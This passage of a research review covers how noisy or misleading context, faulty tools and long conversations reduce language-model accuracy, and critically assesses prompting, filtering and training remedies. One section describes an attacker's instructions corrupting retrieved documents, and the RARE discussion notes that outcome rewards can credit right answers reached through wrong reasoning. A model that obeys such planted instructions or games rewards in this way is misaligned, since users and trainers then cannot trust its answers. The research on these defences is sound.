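| False sum attributed to the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0 |
| Steps left out | 2.2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks added | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) | 0 |

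In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more, and gives away half of the total. The altered solution gave the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 correctly but didn't check the total, so it answered 27 instead of 28. In a different problem, the solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash treated this as a typo, recalculated, and got the right answer.

Wrong sums lowered accuracy by 50–60 percentage points in the two smallest models, Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B. The paper's abstract gives this loss as 50–60% for small models, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points and Ministral 8B lost 29. Dividing accuracy with the wrong sum by accuracy without it gives a rough recovery rate of 28% for Ministral 3B, 74% for GPT-4o-mini and 93% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy.

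These rates may make the larger models look better than they are. Many of the planted errors were obvious, such as 9 × 4 = 15, whereas a model's own mistakes are likely to be ones it finds convincing. The model also did not write the partial solution, and it might examine someone else's work more critically than its own.

The tiny loss from irrelevant remarks is weak evidence that models can filter noise out of a chain of thought, because the test was easy. The researchers kept the correct solution and inserted chatter into it, and in their published example the altered text already contains the final answer. The larger loss from changed units is hard to interpret because some questions did not specify the unit for the answer, so a model that answered in seconds instead of hours might have been right.

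A false remark can also lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't use the number in the remark. In one problem, someone adds five squats to their routine each day. The altered solution reached the right answer, 45, then added that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B did not use the 4, but it treated the daily increase as itself growing by five and answered 60.

Aravindan and Kejriwal cite earlier findings that errors near the end of a reasoning chain do disproportionate damage. One likely reason is that few steps remain in which to detect a late error.

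### Conversations

Errors can also persist in conversations, because the model's earlier replies stay in the context window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems.

One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user might mention the 20 an hour and the target of 60 before mentioning the melting. A model that answers at that point will say three hours. It has made no mistake in reasoning, but its context window will contain a wrong answer when the user mentions the melting.

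Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower, in relative terms, when models received the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it complete. To check whether splitting the instructions had damaged them, Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces at once as a bullet list. Scores then averaged 95.1% of those with the complete instruction, so the rewording caused only a small part of the loss. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 91.7% of the arithmetic problems from the complete instruction, 89.7% from the list and 70.7% in conversation.

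Reasoning models did no better. In conversation, o3 kept 64% of its original score and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%. Their replies were about a third longer than those of other models. Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with what the user had said.

In conversation, the models could often still do the tasks on a good attempt, but their results varied much more than with the complete instruction. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and found that the high score (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between it and a score near the bottom of the range more than doubled. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero to reduce randomness cut the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 with the complete instruction, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversation when the simulated user's wording could still vary.

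#### Missing facts and leftover answers

This experiment adds no irrelevant text, so the 39% does not measure the effect of noise. At first the model lacks a fact it needs, which it can fix by waiting or asking. Noise enters later, when the model's own premature answers remain in the window after the missing facts have arrived.

Another of the paper's conditions helps separate the two. After the usual conversation, the user restated every piece in one final message. The model then had all the facts together, as in the bullet list, and the main difference was that the earlier conversation came before them. The scores below are averages over four tasks.

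| Model | Bullet list (%) | Conversation (%) | Conversation, then everything restated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Restating the facts recovered about half of the loss, leaving GPT-4o-mini 18 points and GPT-4o 14 points below their bullet-list scores. Missing information cannot explain the remaining gap, because the models now had all the facts. The gap is a reasonable estimate of the harm from the leftover conversation, at least for these two models from 2024.

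*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models get lost mainly because they misread what users mean, not because they lack capability. The bullet-list scores support the point about capability, because the models could do most of the tasks once they had the facts. But a full restatement did not solve the problem, so misunderstanding the user is probably not the only cause.

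#### Later results

Other researchers have reproduced the loss. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 60% of their score with all the pieces in one message. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models without special training lost at least 31% on arithmetic problems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar effect on questions that require several facts. Retrieval improved the answers but did not eliminate the loss, and a retrieval method's results on single questions did not predict how well it would hold up in conversation.

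Errors can also build up when every request is clear. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, over eight turns of changes to a program. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the program lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. The new requirements made the task harder, so these results show that mistakes persist but are weak evidence about the effects of noise.

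Long conversations affect some models more than others. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether multimodal assistants, which handle images as well as text, could still use evidence from a user's history as the state of the conversation changed. GPT-5 kept 94.0% of its initially correct answers. It scored 3.4% on the paper's measure of degradation, while the open models scored 43.1% or higher. This task differs from the one with split instructions, so GPT-5 might still commit to an answer too early when a user leaves out a fact.

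### Agents

The same problem is riskier in agents because they act on their conclusions. Suppose the customer with the leaking kettle had bought another kettle in January. The shop's agent asks for orders from March, but the tool is faulty and lists the January order first.

| Step | What the agent does | What it adds to the context window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the date from the first kettle listed | "Bought on 3 January" |
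| 2 | Counts the days to 20 April | "107 days, over the limit of 60" |
| 3 | Refuses the return and updates the customer's account | "Kettle not eligible for return" |

The calculation in step 2 is correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. By step 3, the window contains three statements in favour of refusing that seem to support one another because they all rest on the same wrong record. The agent could still recover by comparing the date with the March date in the customer's message. Recovery becomes harder if the account note later enters another conversation without the order record or the original message.

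Lee and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their finding that tools raised models' scores on clean input but lowered them on every kind of noisy input. In their view, agents rely too heavily on tool output and carry conclusions based on a distractor into later steps. Noise can also lead an agent to choose the wrong tool or search repeatedly, which brings in more irrelevant text. They did not test these explanations separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

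In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues concluded that agents are much more sensitive to noise from tools than to noise from users. The averages below, calculated from their published scores for 25 model settings, show that this depends on the benchmark. τ²-bench is a successor to τ-bench.

| Benchmark | Clean (%) | User noise (%) | Tool noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64 | 56 | 42 |
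| Vitabench | 41 | 33 | 32 |

The large gap on τ²-bench may not be due to distraction. Failed tool calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise, and they deprive the agent of evidence rather than surround it with irrelevant text. Redundant information, which is noise in the strict sense, was among the less harmful kinds. Of the noise in user messages, contradictory instructions did the most harm and ambiguous ones did fairly little.

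For most of the models tested, noise in the middle of a task lowered scores more than noise near the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because an agent is cautious early on and has few choices left near the end, but in the middle it commits to decisions based on the information it has gathered.

One of the paper's measures counts a task as solved only if the final outcome is right and noise has not misled the agent at any step. This excludes right results reached by luck. But it also counts a task as unsolved when the agent follows a misleading result, notices the problem and corrects it, although users would value that ability.

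*AgentNoiseBench* reports that thinking models were generally less robust to noise than others, and describes cases where they mistook noise for an important signal and built an elaborate argument around it. The paper's published scores do not clearly support the general claim. Of the eight models tested with thinking both off and on, six lost a smaller share of their score to tool noise on τ²-bench when thinking was on. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, lost 32% without thinking and 22% with it. The two exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost only one or two percentage points more with thinking on. With user noise, the eight models split evenly. Thinking seems to have helped somewhat against faulty tools on this benchmark, but the comparison cannot show whether even longer reasoning would have helped or hurt.

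## What prompting and context preparation can do

Developers usually can't change how a trained model distributes its attention, but they can change the text in its context and what they ask it to do before answering. The table gives a sample prompt for each of the main methods, written for the shop with the leaking kettle.

| Method | Sample prompt | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore noise | "Some of the text below may not matter. Ignore anything that does not affect the answer." | 1 |
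| Majority vote | The ordinary prompt, sent 20 times; software picks the most common answer | 20 |
| Naming the relevant facts | "List each fact that affects whether the customer can return the kettle. Then answer from those facts." | 1, plus 1 for each fact checked separately |
| Rewriting the input | "Rewrite the question and documents without errors or irrelevant details. Keep every date, limit and condition." | 1 or 2 |
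| Reciting the evidence | "Copy out, word for word, the passages needed to answer the question. Do not answer yet." | 2 |

### Instructions and majority votes

Shi and colleagues tried three remedies on GSM-IC, a set of arithmetic problems that each contain one irrelevant sentence. The first was an instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions". For the second, they added an irrelevant fact, that Liz has four peaches, to the prompt's worked example about Elsa's and Anna's apples. The example's solution left the peaches out, which demonstrated how to handle such a fact. The third was self-consistency, which means sampling several solutions, 20 in this case, and taking the most common answer. The table gives the results for Codex, a 2022 model.

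| Prompt | Chain of thought: accuracy (%) | Chain of thought: solved in every version (%) | Least-to-most: accuracy (%) | Least-to-most: solved in every version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.4 | 6 | 77.5 | 18 |
| With the instruction | 77.8 | 15 | 80.6 | 25 |
| With a distractor in the example | 76.8 | 14 | 80.7 | 28 |
| With both | 78.1 | 17 | 82.8 | 28 |
| Majority of 20 | 88.1 | 30 | 93.4 | 45 |

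The instruction helped a little and required almost no extra computation. Voting helped much more but took 20 times as many calls. With chain of thought, voting cut the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 22.6 points to 7.9. For 55 of the 100 original problems, even the best combination failed on at least one version.

A vote corrects errors that vary between attempts, but not an error that most attempts repeat. If a model answers 185 to the kiwi problem in 12 of 20 attempts and 190 in the other eight, the vote returns the wrong answer, 185. This seems to have happened often on GSM-IC. At least one of the 20 solutions was almost always right, yet the vote with chain of thought was right for only 88.1% of the problems.

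Shi and colleagues also checked whether the simpler remedies harmed performance on ordinary problems. The instruction had no clear effect on Codex's GSM8K accuracy, which went from 60.3% to 58.8% with chain of thought and from 59.8% to 60.3% with least-to-most prompting. Using four worked examples instead of one raised the GSM8K score from 60.3% to 66.3%, but when the prompt also included the instruction, it lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.6% on GSM-IC problems that needed more than two steps. A developer who chose between those two prompts by their GSM8K scores would have picked the one less robust to irrelevant context.

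The instruction helped less on natural text. It raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points in a test with long reports of football games, which already contain plenty of irrelevant detail.

In *R3 Prompting*, Tian, Zhu and colleagues later wrote that telling a model to concentrate on relevant information has a limited effect on its final answer. They instead have the model review the problem, rephrase it and then solve it, in successive rounds. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* tested noise in the worked examples rather than in the problem. Irrelevant steps in the examples lowered accuracy by 1.4% to 19.8%, and neither voting among sampled solutions nor asking the model to correct itself helped much. One likely reason is that the sampled solutions all start from the same flawed examples and so tend to share errors.

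### Naming the relevant facts

A general instruction to ignore noise leaves the model to work out which facts are noise. Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024), in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, make that a separate step. Their method, I³C, works as follows:

1. Software splits the problem into a question and a list of conditions, each with at most one quantity.
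2. A small language model turns each condition and the question into lists of numbers, and the software compares them. A condition becomes a suspect if it scores below 0.5 for similarity to the question or for average similarity to the other conditions.
3. The main model judges whether each suspect is relevant to solving the problem.
4. The software puts these judgements at the start of the prompt, and the main model solves the problem.

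In the paper's example, Steve is 5 feet 6 inches tall and grows 6 inches, Mary is 5 feet tall, and the question asks for Steve's height in inches. The similarity test marks both Mary's height and Steve's growth as suspects. If the software deleted both, the model would lose Steve's growth and answer 66 instead of 72. The third step is meant to keep such necessary facts.

Adding I³C to ordinary chain-of-thought prompts raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 5.1 and 7.8 points on two sets of GSM-IC problems. A fuller version also included, as worked examples, the eight training problems with the least similar conditions. It reached 96.0% and 94.1% on the two sets, compared with 84.3% and 83.0% for the best existing prompt with worked examples.

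Some of the improvement probably has little to do with noise. I³C also added 6.0 points on GSM8K and 9.2 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, although neither set includes an irrelevant fact in every problem as GSM-IC does. Judging each suspect condition makes the model think about the problem before solving it, which could help even when every condition is relevant.

Wu and colleagues say that I³C, unlike voting, does not prompt the model multiple times. But step 3 sends a separate prompt for each suspect, so a problem with three suspects needs at least four calls, still far fewer than 20. A more serious limitation is that the method only checks conditions that look unrelated. The remark about small kiwis might never become a suspect, because it is about the same fruit as the question.

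In *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025) taught models a similar habit by giving them a few worked examples of structured, defensive reasoning about reference documents. A similar prompt for the shop might be: "Before you answer, state which documents bear on the question and which of those you have reason to trust." GPT-4o answered 60% of questions correctly with ten sound references. When an attacker's instructions corrupted one of the ten, its accuracy fell to as low as 3% with an ordinary prompt but was 50% with the defensive examples. The method needs no extra calls, only a longer prompt and answer. However, the test used a deliberate attack, and a planted instruction may be easier to recognise than a true but irrelevant fact.

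### Rewriting the input

In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), Weston and Sukhbaatar call the model twice. In the first call, the model rewrites its input without the parts that could mislead it. In the second, it answers from the rewritten version alone. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an example in which a user asks about an American actor and offers an opinion about the answer. Llama-2-70B-chat wrongly agreed with the user, but it answered correctly when the rewriting step removed the opinion.

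If the first call drops something useful, the second call can't recover it. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) proposes a variant in which the model writes in plain text which passages it will attend to, and the system masks the others. The original text stays intact, and the model can change its selection as it works. Masking may also cause problems, since masking a long stretch of filler lowered small models' scores in the length experiments described earlier.

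A third arrangement keeps the noisy original in the context. In GSM-Noise, Zhang and colleagues asked models to write a refined version of a school arithmetic problem, then solve it in the same reply. This needs only one call, but the model has to write the problem out again. In one of their examples, a couple book five nights at $324 each with a 35% discount, and the price includes a free breakfast worth $34 per person per day. Without refinement, the model subtracted the value of the breakfasts before applying the discount. When it refined the problem first, it left out the breakfasts and applied the discount to the full $1,620.

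The paper reports gains of 2–12% from this prompt. The next table shows accuracy without and with refinement for six of the 14 models. Level 5 is the noisiest, with shuffled sentences, every available irrelevant remark, and frequent errors in grammar and symbols.

| Model | No noise (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.3 → 76.6 | 58.9 → 68.4 | 68.4 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.9 → 84.6 | 70.7 → 81.8 | 81.4 → 83.4 |
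| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5 → 36.1 | 18.9 → 21.4 | 20.2 → 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9 → 87.5 | 82.5 → 82.5 | 83.2 → 80.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 88.0 → 83.6 | 80.7 → 80.9 | 82.3 → 82.7 |
| o3-mini | 87.5 → 88.4 | 85.0 → 87.1 | 85.0 → 85.9 |

Across all 14 models and five noise levels, refinement raised the score in 53 of 70 comparisons and lowered it in 14. The average gain was 1.9 points, just below the range given in the paper's abstract. The two largest gains in this table were at Level 4, where Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had scored about 10 points lower before refinement than they did at the noisier Level 5. An anomaly in those two starting scores may have inflated the gains. The test set had 440 problems, so changes of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

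Refinement also lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 by more than four points each on problems with no noise. The smallest Qwen model often repeated the final question instead of rewriting the problem, which may explain why its score usually fell. The reasoning models o3-mini and QwQ-32B had little to gain from refinement. Zhang and colleagues found that these models already removed noise statement by statement in their long chains of thought.

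### Reciting the evidence

A model can accidentally change a fact when it rewrites its input. Du and colleagues instead asked the model to copy out the relevant evidence. They then put the copy and the question in a new, short prompt, so the long input was not in the context when the model solved the problem.

They tested this with Mistral-7B v0.3 on school arithmetic problems, using essays as filler.

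| Tokens of filler | Answering directly (%) | Reciting first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| 3,750 | 49.3 | 71.4 |
| 7,500 | 43.4 | 66.7 |
| 15,000 | 41.6 | 69.1 |
| 26,250 | 35.5 | 66.7 |

Reciting raised accuracy by 31 points when the context had the most filler. About 6 points of this may come from the two-step procedure itself, because reciting also helped when there was no filler. The task also suited the method, since the evidence was all in one place, included worked steps and looked nothing like the essays.

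GPT-4o gained less on RULER, where the filler is other documents. On questions that could require several documents, reciting raised accuracy by 2.0 to 4.0 points, depending on length. On questions with a single source, it added at most 2.6 points, and nothing at 128,000 tokens, the longest context tested.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate recitation. They left out results for the open models on RULER because those models failed to find the right evidence and scored lower than when they answered directly. The method therefore works best for models that can find the evidence but have trouble using it in a long input.

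### The failures on NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion. They tested Corpus-in-Context prompting, a format designed to help models find and reason over information in a large collection of documents placed in the window. The table shows average scores without and with the format, again as harmonic means over eleven datasets.

| Model | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
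|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 → 34.8 | 34.8 → 32.6 | 24.6 → 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 → 12.0 | 23.0 → 16.7 | 6.3 → 14.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.5 → 45.6 | 49.4 → 48.6 | 41.6 → 42.2 |

Most of the changes are too small to interpret. The starting score for Qwen3-30B-A3B with hard negatives is 41.6 here but 35.0 in the paper's main results, a difference much larger than the apparent effect of the prompt.

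The one large gain, from 6.3 to 14.4, is also misleading. The DeepSeek model's ordinary mean rose from 26.8 to 33.2, but the whole increase came from Self-Awareness and Survival-Instinct, the two tests for signs of potentially harmful behaviour. Its combined score on the other nine datasets fell slightly.

With the prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved in seven of nine comparisons on the retrieval datasets, the kind of task the prompt was designed for. The average gain across all nine was a modest 2.6 points. In the overall average, losses on other tasks, including 12 points on Survival-Instinct with hard negatives, offset this gain.

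Lee and colleagues then tried three automated methods of context engineering, with Gemini 3 doing the preparation:

- GEPA repeatedly revises the prompt after reflecting on how well it worked.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet builds up a memory of useful notes from one problem to the next.
- Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) collects advice in a structured playbook, which could hold up to 80,000 tokens in this test.

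None of the methods noticeably improved robustness. Lee and colleagues explain that the methods often removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information needed for the task. The language model preparing the context was also vulnerable to the noise it was meant to remove.

These results provide limited evidence about filtering, because all three methods mainly improve instructions or notes that carry over between problems, while the noise in NoisyBench changes with each problem. Advice learnt from one set of distractors may not help a model recognise the next, and a long playbook adds more text to the context.

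### Why the results conflict

The type of noise explains much of the difference. Preparing the context helps most when the relevant text is easier to recognise than to use. Separating an arithmetic problem from an essay takes little understanding, so even Mistral-7B could do it. A hard negative resembles the question, so deciding whether it is relevant can be as difficult as answering. A model that would leave small kiwis out of the count will probably keep the remark about them when it rewrites the problem.

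Each method works only if the model has a weakness to correct and enough ability to correct it. Qwen2.5-1.5B couldn't refine problems reliably, and GPT-4o already handled most of them. The gains were clearest for models between these extremes, or when long inputs made an otherwise capable model much worse.

Tasks differ in how easily a model can isolate the evidence. A school problem has a few facts and one question. In τ-bench, which NoisyBench includes, the relevant facts arrive gradually from a customer and several tools, and a detail that looks useless at one step may determine what to do at the next. A method that cleans the input only once, at the start, can't handle this.

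### When filtering pays

Even a filter that removes all the noise can lower accuracy if it also removes facts the model needs. Suppose a model's clean accuracy is 90% and its noisy accuracy is 75%. Let *k* be the chance that the filter keeps every needed fact, and assume that the model always fails when one is missing. Accuracy with the filter is then 0.90 × *k*, so the filter pays only if

0.90 × *k* > 0.75, or *k* > 0.833.

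The filter must therefore have a more than 83% chance of keeping all the facts the model needs. If a problem needs five facts and the filter keeps or loses each independently, it must have a more than 96% chance of keeping each one. In the kettle case, a filter that looks for text about kettles or returns could easily drop "today is 20 April" from the shop's instructions, and the model could no longer count the days.

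The threshold changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of keeping every needed fact must exceed |
|---|---|
| Every request is noisy and the filter removes all the noise | 83% |
| The filter removes the noise from only half of the requests | 91% |
| Only one request in five contains noise, but the filter runs on all of them | 97% |
| The model still answers a quarter of problems correctly after losing a fact | 77% |

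In the basic case, the threshold is noisy accuracy divided by clean accuracy. For Codex on GSM-IC, that is 72.4 / 95.0, or 76%, so even a fairly inaccurate filter could have helped. For o3-mini at the highest noise level in GSM-Noise, it is 85.0 / 87.5, or 97%. As models become more robust to noise, filters must be more accurate to be worth using.

Errors in filtering are also harder to notice than errors in answering. When the full text remains in the window, a developer can compare the answer with the documents the model read. If a filter deletes the current returns policy and leaves the old one, an answer based on the old policy may look consistent with its context. Keeping the original text and a record of each deletion would make such mistakes easier to find.

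### Which advice has been tested

Anthropic and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, both published guides to context engineering in 2025. Lee and colleagues describe the general aim as controlling the information a model receives instead of adding material indiscriminately. Experiments support that aim, since models usually score higher on clean input. But those scores show what a perfect filter could achieve, because the experimenters know exactly which material is noise, while developers have to estimate it.

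The evidence for particular steps is uneven:

- **Ask the model to ignore irrelevant text.** Shi and colleagues found small gains on models from 2022. The instruction is cheap enough to try, but a developer should not rely on it.
- **Extract the evidence and start again with a short prompt.** Du and colleagues found large gains for one small model and modest ones for GPT-4o. The conversation experiments by Laban and colleagues are consistent with this: restating every fact at the end of a long conversation recovered only about half of the loss, possibly because the old messages were still there.
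- **Rewrite untidy requests.** Zhang and colleagues found a small average gain on arithmetic, with losses for some strong models on clean problems.
- **Keep a growing set of notes or instructions.** Lee and colleagues found little benefit under noise. These methods may still help with other problems, such as remembering decisions during a long task.

None of these results comes from a model released in 2026, so a developer using a newer one needs a fresh comparison. One way is to run a sample of real requests in three forms: unchanged, cleaned by hand, and cleaned by the proposed filter. If cleaning by hand barely improves accuracy, noise is not the main problem and no filter is likely to help. If cleaning by hand improves accuracy a lot but the filter does not, the developer can check whether the filter removed needed facts or left distractors in, and loosen or tighten it accordingly.

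## What training can do

Further training changes a model's parameters, unlike prompts and filters, which a developer has to apply to every request. The usual method is to add noise to problems with known answers and train the model to solve them.

### Training on problems with distractors

Yang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 model with about one billion parameters. They used 30,000 problems from GSM-DC, the arithmetic test in which a program generates each problem and a solution containing only the necessary steps. The training sets differed in how many distractors the problems included. For a two-step problem, "light" noise meant at most two distractors, "medium" meant three or four, and "hard" meant five or more.

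In an early experiment, the model trained on problems with 2 to 7 steps and did badly on longer ones, so Yang and colleagues trained it on problems with up to 15 steps and tested it on problems with up to 22. The table shows step accuracy, which counts a solution only if every step is relevant and correct.

| Distractors in training | 2–15 steps, clean (%) | 2–15 steps, noisy (%) | 16–22 steps, clean (%) | 16–22 steps, noisy (%) |
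|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

On problems of familiar length, distractors lowered accuracy by 46 points for the model trained without them, but by only 4 points for the model trained on hard noise, whose accuracy on clean problems was no lower. Most of the improvement came from choosing the right quantities. With the mixed training set, path accuracy, which ignores calculation errors, rose from 41.3% to 74.7% on noisy problems.

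Training with more noise than the test contained worked better than matching the test's noise level. On test problems with light noise, the model trained on hard noise scored 78.4% and the one trained on light noise scored 67.2%.

The gains on longer problems were much smaller, partly because length hurt accuracy more than noise did. Without distractors, the accuracy of the model trained on clean problems fell from 82.0% to 17.1% when the problems became longer. Adding distractors lowered it by only another 4 points. GSM-DC also limits the total size of a problem, so a long solution leaves less room for distractors. Training on hard noise raised accuracy by 5.4 points on the longer noisy problems and by 2.8 points on the longer clean ones, so some of the gain did not come from resisting noise.

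The gain from the mixed set barely extended beyond the training range. On noisy problems with 16 steps, one more than the training maximum, accuracy rose from 22.0% with clean training to 33.3% with mixed training. On problems with 17 to 22 steps, it averaged 11.7% with clean training and 12.4% with mixed. The model had learnt to leave out irrelevant quantities, but not to reason over much longer chains.

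The scores for light and medium noise are harder to explain. Models trained on either did worse than the clean-trained model on longer problems, and on shorter ones without noise. If distractors in training simply helped, both would have scored between the clean-trained model and the one trained on hard noise. Yang and colleagues conclude that difficult distractors matter more than varied ones. This may be because a hard problem mentions many quantities even when its solution is short, which prepares the model for the crowded text of longer problems. That would not explain why a few distractors were worse than none. The table gives one score for each training set, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

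All these models underwent what Yang and colleagues call continued pretraining, which updates every parameter. It worked better than LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains only a small set of added parameters. Yang and colleagues write that continued pretraining gives strong robustness even without distractors in the training data. That robustness may be strong compared with LoRA's, but a model whose score falls from 82.0% to 35.9% is not robust by ordinary standards.

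### Searching with a step-scoring model

Yang and colleagues also tried to improve the trained models' answers by searching among possible solutions:

1. The trained model proposes several possible next steps.
2. A second model, called a process reward model, scores each partial solution.
3. The software keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The process repeats until the solutions are complete, and the software returns the one with the highest score.

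They inserted irrelevant quantities and wrong calculations into some solutions and trained the scoring model to tell these solutions from valid ones. In the supermarket problem described earlier, the model should score a necessary step about the Zion Markets in Science Park higher than one about the supermarkets on Engineering Campus.

On longer noisy problems, the search raised the score of the model trained on hard noise from 18.6% to 24.2%. The model trained on medium noise gained the most, 6.3 points, but reached only 13.5%, about the same as the clean-trained model without the search. On problems of familiar length, the search added between 0.5 and 4.3 points.

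The baseline was ordinary generation, so some of the improvement may come from considering several candidates instead of one. A majority vote over the same number of attempts would have been a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues see the gain as a sign of reinforcement learning's potential, but the search only selects among the model's outputs and does not train the model on the scores.

### NoisyInstruct and the Rationale-Aware Reward

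Lee and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of tasks. Their dataset, NoisyInstruct, starts from questions and answers in mathematics, coding, science, conversation, safety and several languages. They added hints and distractors. A hint gives useful background without stating the answer, such as an explanation of when a line touches a curve at exactly one point. The distractors are of the same three kinds as in NoisyBench. Each example contains one of four combinations:

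- the question alone
- the question and a hint
- the question and a distractor
- the question, a distractor and a hint

The last combination is especially useful because the model can't do well using only the question and has to find the helpful text among the unhelpful.

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of training on this data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce both the answer and the helpful reference. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the model attempted each question three times. A judge model compared each final answer with the known one, and the reward also depended on the answer's format. Training then made the attempts that scored above the average for the three more likely.

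The third method kept the outcome reward and added the Rationale-Aware Reward, or RARE. The model had to copy or paraphrase the helpful information in a marked part of its reasoning. A judge compared this passage with the known source and scored it one or zero.

Suppose the question is whether the customer can return the leaking kettle, and the known source is the shop's current policy. The model writes, "Gift cards never expire, so the shop accepts returns at any time. Yes." The outcome reward gives full marks because the answer is right, even though the reasoning is wrong. RARE gives nothing for the quotation because the model did not quote the policy. If each part is worth one point, the attempt gets one out of two. An attempt that quoted the 60-day limit and answered yes would get both points.

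The added reward also helps when all the attempts reach the right answer. If three attempts all correctly answer yes, the outcome reward gives them the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. RARE can still give a higher score to the one that used the right source.

RARE needs a known source for each question and a judge that can recognise a good paraphrase, but only during training. It also rewards finding the source more directly than using it. A model that quoted the policy correctly, ignored it, and reached the right answer from the gift-card page would still earn both points.

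### Results on NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues tested the trained models on the eleven datasets of NoisyBench. The table gives ordinary means calculated from the published scores, because scores near zero distort the paper's harmonic means.

| Model | Noise | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 46.6 | 31.9 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
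| Qwen3-4B | Random chat | 43.0 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 36.2 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chat | 37.2 | 26.0 | 35.2 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 52.6 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
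| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chat | 53.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the mean in seven of the nine rows, often by more than ten points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. The only exception they list is the DeepSeek model with hard negatives. With random documents, they report that the same model's harmonic mean fell by 23.3%, but this was because its score on one tool task dropped from 1.7 to 1.1. Its ordinary mean rose by five points.

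The outcome reward raised the mean in eight of the nine rows, by an average of 3.3 points across all nine. Adding RARE raised it in every row, by another 2.3 points on average. The total gain was largest for the DeepSeek model, at 8.8 points, and smallest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 2.1. Lee and colleagues also found that the share of reasoning chains that followed a distractor fell steadily during training with RARE.

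#### Checking the headline gain

The largest gain that Lee and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B does not follow from their own scores. They give its average score with random documents as 35.7 before training with RARE and 55.5 after, an increase of 55.4%. But the harmonic mean of the trained model's eleven scores is about 44.6, which makes the increase 25%. The ordinary mean, 51.0, does not match the reported average either. The trained model's score of 33.4 on BBEH-Mini, a test of logic, also looks out of place, because it scored about 22 on the same test with the other two kinds of noise.

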